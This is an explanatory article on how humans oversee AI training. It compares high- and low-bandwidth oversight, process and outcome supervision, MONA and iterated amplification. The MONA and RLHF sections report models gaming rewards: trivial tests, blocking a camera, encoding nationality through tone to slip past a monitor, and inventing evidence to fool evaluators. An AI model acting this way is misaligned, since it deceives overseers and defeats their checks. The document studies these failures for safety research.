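# High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth human oversight of AI systems

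## Two kinds of human oversight and what separates them

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by at least one person who has the authority to change what the system does or what results from it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines it in roughly this way, and distinguishes people who watch a system in real time from people who review its work afterwards. Oversight can take place once a system is in use or earlier, during training, when a person's judgement becomes part of what the system learns from.

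Somebody has to decide how much of an AI's work a person will look at. The person might read the whole task and everything the AI did with it, a few words at a time, or only the final answer. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) called two such arrangements "high bandwidth oversight" and "low bandwidth oversight". His definitions are narrower than these names suggest, and "bandwidth" can be read in at least two ways he did not intend.

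### Training on human judgement

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and changes so that the behaviour that earned high rewards becomes more frequent. A programmer can write a rule that calculates the reward for a board game, where winning is easy to define, but nobody can write one for a helpful summary of a contract. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the difficulty to users understanding the objective only implicitly. People can recognise a good summary without being able to explain how they do it.

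Learning from human feedback gets around this by having people rate what the system produces, or pick the better of two attempts, when they cannot specify what they want. People are far too slow to judge every attempt during training, so developers collect a limited number of judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores new attempts, and reinforcement learning trains the system to get higher scores.

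If the judges missed errors or gave high marks to confident prose, the reward model learns to do the same. The system can then score well without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

Judges can also differ in what they assess. Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result alone, while process supervision is feedback on the steps the system took to reach it. A teacher marking a sum can mark only the last line, which is outcome supervision, or mark every line, which is process supervision. Reward models can learn from either kind of feedback. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls those that score intermediate steps "process reward models".

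### Where human judgement runs short

All of this assumes a person who can tell good work from bad. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, supervision stops scaling easily when an agent acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise. Length has the same effect, because a reviewer with an hour can't properly judge work that takes a day to read, even if the work is elementary and the agent produced it slowly.

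The research field that deals with this is called scalable oversight, and its two standard definitions emphasize different human limits, time and skill. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite both and argue that time will be the first limit, because the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm people long before that output exceeds what experts can understand.

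Software development offers the best evidence for this so far. Programmers submit edited code as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before the code enters the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that period, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

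The share of changes that the company's engineers reversed declined slightly, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality. This is a coarse test, though, because undetected defects don't lead to reversals. The company was also an unusually keen adopter of AI tools and had no cap on its spending on them, so its figures are probably near the high end.

Bodkin and colleagues found a related pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author continued to review about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. But the number of comments per thousand lines of human-reviewed code fell. By June 2026, the rate was 36% of its early-2024 level for code with signs of AI use and 46% for code without them. The second decline is hard to explain just by AI authorship making reviewers careless. Reviewers may have had too much code to review overall,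 or much of the code without signs of AI use may have been written with AI help that went undetected, since the detection method gives only a minimum estimate.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report that writing code with AI adds to the burden of review, partly because of the volume and size of the changes, and that this can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped checks. Some developers have dropped human review altogether. The company StrongDM, for example, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code.

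Code review checks finished work, and its results need not be used in training. But people get tired whether they are reviewing code or giving feedback for training, and in training the judgements they make while tired go into the reward model.

The evidence on skill is thinner. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a chain of overseers in which each level supervises a stronger one, and rates their strength in Elo points, the scale used in chess. A 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and about 9% to 14% of the time in three other games. The rates fell further as the gap grew. These figures are numerical examples from a model and don't measure how often human overseers succeed, but they suggest that the form of the contest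 matters a great deal at a given gap in skill.

Most of the remedies researchers have proposed let a person judge smaller pieces or use other AI systems to help them judge. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### Saunders's two overseers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised one of these remedies, iterated amplification. A person works on a task with several copies of the current AI model, each of which takes a subtask. Developers then train a new model to imitate the person and these helpers working together, but to run much faster. The person gets copies of the new model as helpers, and the cycle repeats. All of the final system's behavior derives from how that person, the overseer, handled the individual pieces of work.

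Saunders wanted to know how likely this approach was to work. As he read Christiano, success means only producing an agent about as capable as one from a known unsafe training method, and doesn't require that the agent never make a catastrophic mistake. To judge even that limited claim, Saunders needed to know what the overseer does, and he found two incompatible descriptions in Christiano's writing.

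A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who receives an input and has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with it. The person may read as much of the input as time allows, delegate subtasks, and look at the results. Requests are in ordinary language, and the main requirement is that the person tries to be helpful. This is much like how a competent employee works, and it is what most people picture when they first hear of the scheme.

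A low-bandwidth overseer may process only inputs from a finite set. This restriction covers the original question and every answer to a subquestion. Christiano guesses that a safe set would have around a hundred million members, which limits each input to about ten words of English. The overseer passes anything longer, unread, to other copies of itself.

Designers accept this handicap for the sake of security. Christiano's post *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively, such as blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument. Since the helpers in iterated amplification are copies, an input that corrupts one will corrupt any other that reads it, and a corrupted copy can pass it along. If the overseer only ever sees a small set of inputs, the designers have some chance of verifying that none of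 them is an attack. Christiano hopes to keep breaking questions down until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack.

Saunders warned that readers become overconfident in iterated amplification if they combine their own intuition that it is plausible with Christiano's confidence in it, because the two concern different schemes. Readers who find it plausible are usually imagining the high-bandwidth version, in which sensible people have an afternoon to think. Christiano's confidence, as Saunders understood it, was mainly in the low-bandwidth version. Saunders noted that he was summarising his impression of Christiano's posts and could have misread them.

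His two overseers are also far apart on a continuous scale, so a person with five minutes to read two pages fits neither definition.

### Three things that "bandwidth" can mean

Saunders uses "bandwidth" to mean how much the overseer takes in before making a single judgement. Oversight also differs in whether the overseer judges the steps of the work or its result, and in how much feedback the system receives, from a yes or no to pages of comments. These three features vary independently, as a few cases show.

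| Overseer | Intake per judgement | Steps or result | Feedback returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth overseer | A few words | Steps, each tiny | A short reply |
| High-bandwidth overseer | Up to a day's reading | Steps, each a sizeable subtask | A full written answer |
| Clerk with an answer key | One number | Result | Right or wrong (one bit) |
| Grader of a finished report | 100 pages | Result | Pass or fail (one bit) |
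| Editor of the same report | 100 pages | Result | Dozens of comments |

The clerk and the grader both judge results and both return a single bit, but one reads a number and the other reads 100 pages. The grader and the editor read the same pages and differ only in what they send back. The clerk and the low-bandwidth overseer each take in almost nothing, yet the overseer works inside the process and the clerk sees only where it ended. (The last column fits iterated amplification a little awkwardly. There the overseer carries out the step, and the model learns to imitate the reply, so the reply is itself the feedback.)

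How much an overseer takes in is separate from whether it sees the steps of the work or only the results, so "low bandwidth" does not mean "outcomes only". Small inputs protect a low-bandwidth overseer from attack. Someone grading a finished 100-page report sees only the outcome but lacks this protection, because the report has ample room for a manipulative passage. A low-bandwidth scheme also shows steps of the work to some copy of the overseer, which outcome supervision never does. Both distinctions affect whether oversight works, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

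Even careful measurements can conflate the quantities. The code-review studies count comments, which are feedback returned, and treat a decline in comments as a sign that reviewers are taking in less. That may well be right, but a reviewer who approves a change without commenting could have read every line of it, and neither He and colleagues nor Bodkin and colleagues can see how much anyone read.

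### A contract with a definition on page 143

Suppose a company asks an AI what it would cost to leave a 200-page contract. The AI reads the contract and writes a clear report that puts the cost at $2 million and cites the right clause. That clause requires the company to pay a "fee", which comes to $2 million under the ordinary meaning of the word. But a definition on page 143 changes the meaning of "fee", and under that definition the cost is $5 million.

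An overseer who judges only the result sees "$2 million" and has nothing to compare it with. The mistake may not surface until the company has left and the bill arrives. An overseer who judges the steps sees the AI find the clause, read off the fee and work out the sum. Each of those steps looks sound, because the AI's mistake was failing to ask whether the contract defines the word.

Overseers also differ in how much they read. At two minutes a page, the whole contract takes six hours and forty minutes, so a high-bandwidth overseer with a day could read all of it, while one with 15 minutes would get through about seven pages. A low-bandwidth overseer never reads a page, and the error is found only if one of the tiny questions in the chain is whether "fee" has a special meaning somewhere else. Feedback also varies in how much information it carries. If the overseer replies only "wrong", the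 fault could be anywhere in the 200 pages, whereas a note that page 143 redefines "fee" identifies it.

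## Judging each step or judging only the result

Process supervision and outcome supervision differ in what the overseer judges and usually in how much feedback the model gets. Both differences are separate from how much the overseer reads, which is what Saunders meant by "bandwidth".

### From a label to a change in behaviour

Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem line by line. Outcome supervision needs only one label, for the final answer, and a program with an answer key can usually supply it. In process supervision, a person reads the lines in order and provides labels for the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that contained false information or made the right answer unreachable unless the model undid it. Every step before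 that one counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

Developers can train on such labels directly or use them to train a reward model. An outcome-supervised reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, while a process-supervised one learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) ranked whole solutions by multiplying a process-supervised model's probabilities that the individual steps were correct. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of about 0.90, and lowering one of them to 20% reduces the score to about 0.18.

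The two signals reinforce different things. In the purest outcome-based method that Uesato and colleagues tried, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a program discarded those with wrong answers, and the model trained on the rest. It learned to copy everything in those solutions, including any faulty reasoning. In their process-based version, the model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the reward model picked one, and the solution continued from there. A step could therefore be reinforced for its own quality, even if the final answer was wrong.

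### How many bits a label carries

The information in a pass/fail label depends on how predictable the label is. If a fraction p of attempts pass, the label carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail label carries the most information on average, one bit, when half the attempts pass. When only 1% pass, it carries about 0.08 bits, because 99 labels in 100 report an expected failure. Lightman and colleagues make the same point qualitatively, noting that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking one more "wrong" adds little information.

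Labels on 50 steps can carry up to 50 bits, but only if every label is as unpredictable as a coin toss and independent of the others. In a more realistic case, an attempt passes exactly when all 50 steps are right, each step independently has the same chance of being wrong, and 1% of attempts pass. Each step is then right about 91% of the time, and the 50 labels together carry about 21 bits. In both mathematics experiments, the annotators looked only for the first mistake, which leaves 51 possible verdicts, one for each step and one for "no mistake".

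| Feedback on a 50-step attempt | Most it can carry | When 1% of attempts pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Position of the first mistake | 5.7 bits | 4.8 bits |
| Independent label on every step | 50 bits | 21 bits |

Even the position of the first mistake carries about sixty times as much information as the verdict in this case, and identifying it may take the overseer no extra work. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, the only way to establish that a solution is correct is to look for its first mistake. An overseer who finds the mistake but reports only "fail" discards most of what they learned from reading the solution.

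Outcome supervision needs much less human input when there is an answer key. Uesato and colleagues count one to four tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of human input per question for a final answer, and hundreds for a worked solution. Bits also measure only the size of the feedback. If the annotator marks the wrong step as the mistake, the longer feedback does more harm than a plain "fail" would.

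### Two experiments on mathematics

Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They counted wrong final answers and, separately, "trace errors", where the final answer was right but annotators found at least one wrong step.

Outcome-based and process-based training led to nearly the same accuracy on final answers. A model trained only on whether its answers were right missed 23.5% of the problems. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions, which was the process-based method in this comparison, missed 22.3%. But 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's right answers contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% for the model trained on human solutions. One solution included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day" and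 still reached the correct number of face masks.

The trace figures are noisy. If a step counts as faulty only when both annotators marked it, the figures are 7.9% for the outcome-based model and 4.8% for the process-based model. If one annotator's mark is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%. The process-based model does better either way, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

A reward model trained only on final answers matched human labels of individual steps more often (85%) than it matched the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that this is because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Training against this reward model instead of directly against correct answers reduced trace errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers. In other domains,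 bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems (the MATH dataset) and far more labels. OpenAI's labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, compared with the 1,560 solutions that Uesato's team had annotated, and the company published the labels as PRM800K. Most of the solutions had wrong answers but were rated highly by the current reward model, so each of these had to contain a mistake that the model had missed.

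The generator produced up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and a reward model selected one. The process-supervised model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. It beat both the outcome-supervised model and a majority vote among the solutions, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the process-supervised model scored 72.9%, the outcome-supervised model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

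Those two reward models had learned from different data, so the team ran a more controlled test. They used the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. Step labels produced better reward models than answer-checking at every amount of data. They also did better than a stricter form of outcome supervision, in which the large model marked as wrong any solution that contained a faulty step. This stricter form did better than answer-checking alone. Answer-checking therefore did worse partly because it rewarded correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, and the remaining gap is presumably because outcome labels don't show where the mistake was.

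Safety measures often make a system less capable, and this loss of capability is called an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics. But they used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the generator with reinforcement learning. Choosing among solutions is much less likely to exploit a reward model's errors than training against it is.

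### Reasoning trained on answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by judging its results, with no human labels on its steps. A program compared final answers with a key or ran code against test cases. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

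For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training strengthened those that scored above the group's average and weakened those below it. Every token of an answer shared the same credit, so a mistaken step in a successful answer was strengthened as much as the step that corrected it. If all 16 answers are wrong, the accuracy reward provides no training signal. At a 1% pass rate, about 85% of groups would contain no correct answer, which is another form of the 0.08-bit problem. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already solve sometimes.

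DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because models learn to hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models is expensive and complicates the work. The company had tried process reward models early on. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from its report, lists two further reasons for dropping them: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

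Only the two reasons about steps are specific to process supervision. The other objections apply to any learned judge, and DeepSeek also avoided learned judges of outcomes on the same tasks. It needed neither kind of judge because answers in mathematics and code can be checked automatically. For general helpfulness and safety, where no such check exists, it went back to learned reward models. In the final stage, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

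R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

### Whether step labels are necessary in theory

R1-Zero learned without step labels, but it might have needed less data with them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a limit on how much step labels can reduce the data needed. In their setting, every step has a true score, and the learner sees many attempts but only the total score for each. From a set of candidate scoring rules, it picks the one whose step scores add up most closely to the observed totals. Similarly, someone with enough shopping receipts that list the items but only the total price can work out the price of each item, provided the items appear in varied combinations.

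With n attempts of H steps each, the learned rule misjudges the total score that a new policy (a way of choosing actions) would earn by at most roughly

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n ).

Here |R| is the number of candidate rules and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C, the coverage term, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data contain that combination. A simple analysis of outcome data would compare whole attempts, which can make the ratio exponentially larger. Jia and colleagues show that comparing single steps is enough, as is usually required under process supervision. Outcome supervision therefore needs more data than process supervision by only a polynomial factor in H.

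This is compatible with the calculation in bits, because a single verdict carries little information but many verdicts together can identify which steps are good. The polynomial factor can still be large, since the bound guarantees the same accuracy at twice the length only with eight times as many attempts.

Coverage is also hard to get for a language model, because the "situation" is normally all the text so far, and long texts seldom recur. C can then be as large as the ratio for whole attempts, in which case the two signals are level only because the guarantee is weak for both. The theorem also assumes that the totals are true scores. If a human overseer approves bad work, that assumption fails, and more data makes the learner better at predicting the overseer's mistakes.

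### Step labels without human labellers

Paying people to label each step is expensive, so much of the later work generates the labels automatically. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several ways to do this. In one, Math-Shepherd, a model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step scores well if many of the continuations reach the right answer. LeanPRM itself takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language.

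Continuations have to be scored with care, because any step taken from a strong position looks good if it is judged only by the prospects of success after it. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's "advantage", or how much it improves those prospects compared with the policy's usual next step, can serve as an optimal step reward.

Outside mathematics there is often neither an answer key nor a proof checker. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when an AI agent acts in software, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. It adds that a learned judge of steps is as open to gaming as a learned judge of results, and proposes fixed programmatic checks on each step instead. Even within mathematics, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng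 and colleagues (2024) that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. These difficulties explain why step labels are hard to get outside mathematics, but they don't establish how much such labels would help. This later work reports no result similar in size to Lightman's.

### The safety case and its test in MONA

Both mathematics papers attribute the safety argument for process supervision to Stuhlmüller and Byun's (2022) essay *Supervise process, not outcomes*. In their account, a good outcome is only a proxy for good behaviour, and a system optimised for the proxy may learn strategies that people find hard to understand. Process supervision instead directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. This argument does not depend on process supervision solving more problems.

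Uesato and colleagues also argue that judging each step reduces the incentive for tampering, which means corrupting the source of the feedback. An assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction can gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, an action may still change their preferences, but it gets no credit for the higher ratings that later actions receive as a result. Developers could instead penalise tampering whenever they notice it, but these nudges are difficult to detect.

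Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, made this into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its own reward plus the expected rewards of everything after it, so a late payoff strengthens the early actions that set it up. MONA drops the later rewards and puts the overseer's approval in their place:

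- Ordinary training maximises r(now) + γ r(next) + γ² r(after that) + …, where γ discounts the future.
- MONA maximises r(now) + approval(now).

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer may look as far ahead as they can, but the estimate must not depend on what the action actually leads to.

MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacks, which are plans that earn an undeserved reward only through two or more steps together. Labelling every step is not enough to prevent them. In the main experiments, the ordinary agents received the same step-level rewards as the MONA agents, and the training differed only in whether earlier steps were also credited with later rewards.

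In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for the test cases if they were valid and correct. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

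In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to pass nationality on through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio as very low, but described an English teacher with identical finances as having a dangerously thin margin. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not.

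The third was a small grid world in which a camera ended the episode once a block fell into a hole. Agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice, but the fully myopic agent did not.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval score in the loan task with the result of letting a frozen model finish the job. The coded summaries came back, because the frozen model also responded to their tone. Sampling continuations is an inexpensive way to label steps, but by the same reasoning the labels are safe only when the final score is. An answer key in mathematics may be good enough, but if the final score can be gamed, the labels will reward steps that game it.

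These tests are small. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the coding prompt instructed the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. MONA also does not address single-step hacks, such as flattery or code that lists the expected test outputs. The agent still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the person who gives it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step the largest unit the overseer can judge accurately, which assumes that such a unit exists.

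### Results that only look right

Judging only the result gives a good signal only if the judge can recognise a good result. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when judges often can't. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, and ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) without knowing which were which, and earned more when they were right.

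| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. Each question had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. After training, the models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Their programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write, but failed on others. Nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception. For programming, the researchers rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, to approximate how people check code.

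Bandwidth in Saunders's sense confounds this result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read properly in three minutes, so the evaluators took in too little. They also returned only a verdict, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two limits. An evaluator with an hour, or with an assistant to write critiques, might have caught much of the invented evidence. The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters. The study is still good evidence that common training methods can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

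### Steps that only look right

Judges of individual steps make the same sort of mistake. One of the errors that Lightman and colleagues publish involves two bags, each holding one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to hers, and the task is to find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents. The model reasoned that there are five ways to exchange a matching ball, one for each colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from. The process reward model accepted the mistaken step and the wrong answer that followed. Training against a judge like this would reinforce plausible counting arguments, some of them false.

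Labelling steps took effort even in school mathematics. Labellers for PRM800K had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test, and Uesato's team discarded about 20% of its annotations because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous. The written steps may also leave out how the model reached its answer. Developers can read a model's reasoning without grading it, which at least avoids rewarding the model for making the reasoning look good.

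Process supervision also limits what a system can learn. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a layout's area and power consumption are easy to measure but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA could hardly have produced it, because no overseer would have approved of the move beforehand. An overseer who rejects every strategy they cannot follow will reject brilliant strategies as well as dangerous ones. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss too great for the systems of early 2025 and did not recommend training them with MONA.

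Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. R1-Zero fits this rule well. But when a task has no reliable measure of success, often nobody is sure what a good step looks like either.

### The contract under both signals

In the earlier contract example, the AI missed a definition of "fee" on page 143, so it put the cost of leaving at $2 million instead of $5 million. Suppose the company trains its AI on 1,000 old contracts, and 200 of them contain an easily missed detail that changes the answer.

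Under outcome supervision with a sound answer key, an AI that looks up definitions passes all 1,000 contracts, while one that never does passes 800. The labels don't cover definitions, but attempts that include looking them up earn more reward, so the AI learns to do it routinely. If the people who compiled the key also skipped the definitions, an AI that checks them is marked wrong on 200 contracts, and it learns to stop looking them up even as its scores improve.

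Process supervision takes more labour. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a legal compliance assistant reasons in 12 steps. An expert or a reward model must label all 12 steps, while outcome supervision needs only one verdict. At that rate, 1,000 contracts need up to 12,000 labels. A labeller who looks only for false statements will pass the faulty analysis, since every line in it seems true. But the PRM800K labellers could also mark a step down as unreasonable. A labeller who knows that contracts often redefine ordinary words can do the same when the AI reads off the fee without checking how the contract defines its terms, even if the labeller doesn't know the right answer and hasn't seen page 143.

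Suppose the AI first chooses which pages a lawyer will see, and the lawyer then checks the AI's estimate against those pages. Ordinary training rewards the AI for leaving out page 143, because the lawyer then approves the $2 million estimate. Under MONA, the reward for choosing pages depends only on the lawyer's judgment of that choice when the AI makes it, so the AI gains nothing from hiding the page to get its estimate approved. But if the lawyer approves selections that contain no definitions, the AI will learn to make such selections.

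## Iterated amplification with an overseer who can read the whole task

In iterated amplification, the overseer does a step of the work rather than evaluating it. Saunders uses "bandwidth" to mean how much a person takes in per judgement. A high-bandwidth overseer can read any part of the task until time runs out.

### The training loop

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the method with a model M, a person H and an operation called Amp. Amp(M) is the combined system in which H answers a question and may put subquestions to M along the way. Training works like this:

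1. H receives a question x, sends subquestions to copies of M, reads the replies and writes an answer, Amp(M)(x).
2. Developers adjust M so that its own unaided answer, M(x), comes closer to Amp(M)(x).
3. H gets the improved M as a helper, and the cycle starts again.

Step 2 minimises the imitation loss

L(M) = E_x [ ‖ M(x) − Amp(M)(x) ‖ ],

which is the expected distance, over the training questions, between what the model answers alone and what the person answers with its help. For text, the distance is in practice a measure of how badly the model predicted the person's words. The formula contains no answer key. The only standard is what the person would say, and that standard rises as the helpers get better.

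At first M answers at random and can't help H, so it can only learn the answers that H could give alone. Once M has learned those, H can ask M for them and spend the time on something harder. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* supposes that amplification adds an amount *a* to the system's ability and that distillation, the training step, loses an amount *d*, so a round is worth running only if *a* is greater than *d*.

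### HCH, the limit of the loop

If M ever matched Amp(M) on every question, further rounds would change nothing. M would then answer as a person with access to M would, and so would each copy of M that the person consulted. Christiano calls this endless tree of consultations HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Hubinger notes that training reaches it only with unlimited data, time and model size.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* comes from Ought, a non-profit that studied how to split up reasoning. It describes a finite version in which each worker has 15 minutes and the whole tree has a fixed budget of calls. If each worker asks ten subquestions and the tree goes six levels below the top, it contains 1,111,111 workers. At 15 minutes each, they would do about 139 working years of thinking on one question. Distillation is supposed to compress that work into a model that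 answers quickly, but the model doesn't retain the tree and may reach its answers in a completely different way.

Supporters of HCH favor it because everyone in it is a person trying to help. Its safety therefore depends on who those people are and how they behave when they can see only their own part of the work.

### The contract, two levels down

The company from the earlier example wants to know what it would cost to leave its 200-page contract. The right answer is $5 million, because page 143 redefines "fee". Suppose every overseer has 15 minutes, enough to read about seven pages.

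The overseer at the top asks which clause governs leaving, reads it and sees that the company owes a "fee". She then asks a helper whether the contract gives that word a special meaning. The helper has the same contract and the same 15-minute limit, so he divides the document into 40 blocks of five pages and asks a further helper about each block. One of these helpers reads pages 141 to 145 in ten minutes and sends back the definition. The other 39 reply "nothing here". The first helper passes the definition up, and the overseer at the top calculates the answer, $5 million.

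No one in the tree read more than a few pages, but together they read all 200. The model trains on the original question and the final answer, and if it learns well, it will later estimate the cost of an exit without helpers.

All of this depends on the overseer at the top asking about the word. If she doesn't, the tree returns $2 million even though everyone in it has done what they were asked.

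### The loop with a script in place of a person

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ran the loop on five small computing problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. In one of them, the model receives a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of 64 items to a new position, and has to say where an item lands after k applications. The problem splits neatly, because

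σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

You can find where an item lands after 32 applications of the rule by asking where it lands after 16, then asking where an item in that position lands after another 16. Questions about two or three applications need no help from the model, because the result of a single application can be looked up. Once the model has learned to answer those, it can help with four to seven applications, and so on up to 63.

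A hard-coded algorithm did the splitting in place of a person. A second model learned to predict the algorithm's output, so training required only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm per problem. Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification solved all five problems, at worst modestly more slowly than ordinary training, and used about twice as much computation per question.

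The experiments show that a model can learn from targets built out of its own earlier answers without errors accumulating, an encouraging result that was not obvious beforehand. They are not evidence about high-bandwidth oversight itself, because the script never received the whole problem and handled questions and answers only a few symbols long. The information it received was closer to what a low-bandwidth overseer would see. Christiano and colleagues also say explicitly that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can break down interesting real tasks.

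### People with ten minutes each

Ought and its collaborators tried to find that out with human volunteers. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment from late 2018 in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming problems in ten-minute shifts, each inheriting the previous programmer's notes and code. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

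The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The average of 72 minutes per problem would often have been enough for a lone programmer, but the effort was uneven, and 15 of the chains had five players or fewer. The longest chain reached 41 players and failed with a one-line bug still in the code. Finding the bug required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. One participant later recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. Turns went better when the previous player had left a clear next step.

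Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. Their players also formed a chain, whereas iterated amplification uses a tree whose branches work separately.

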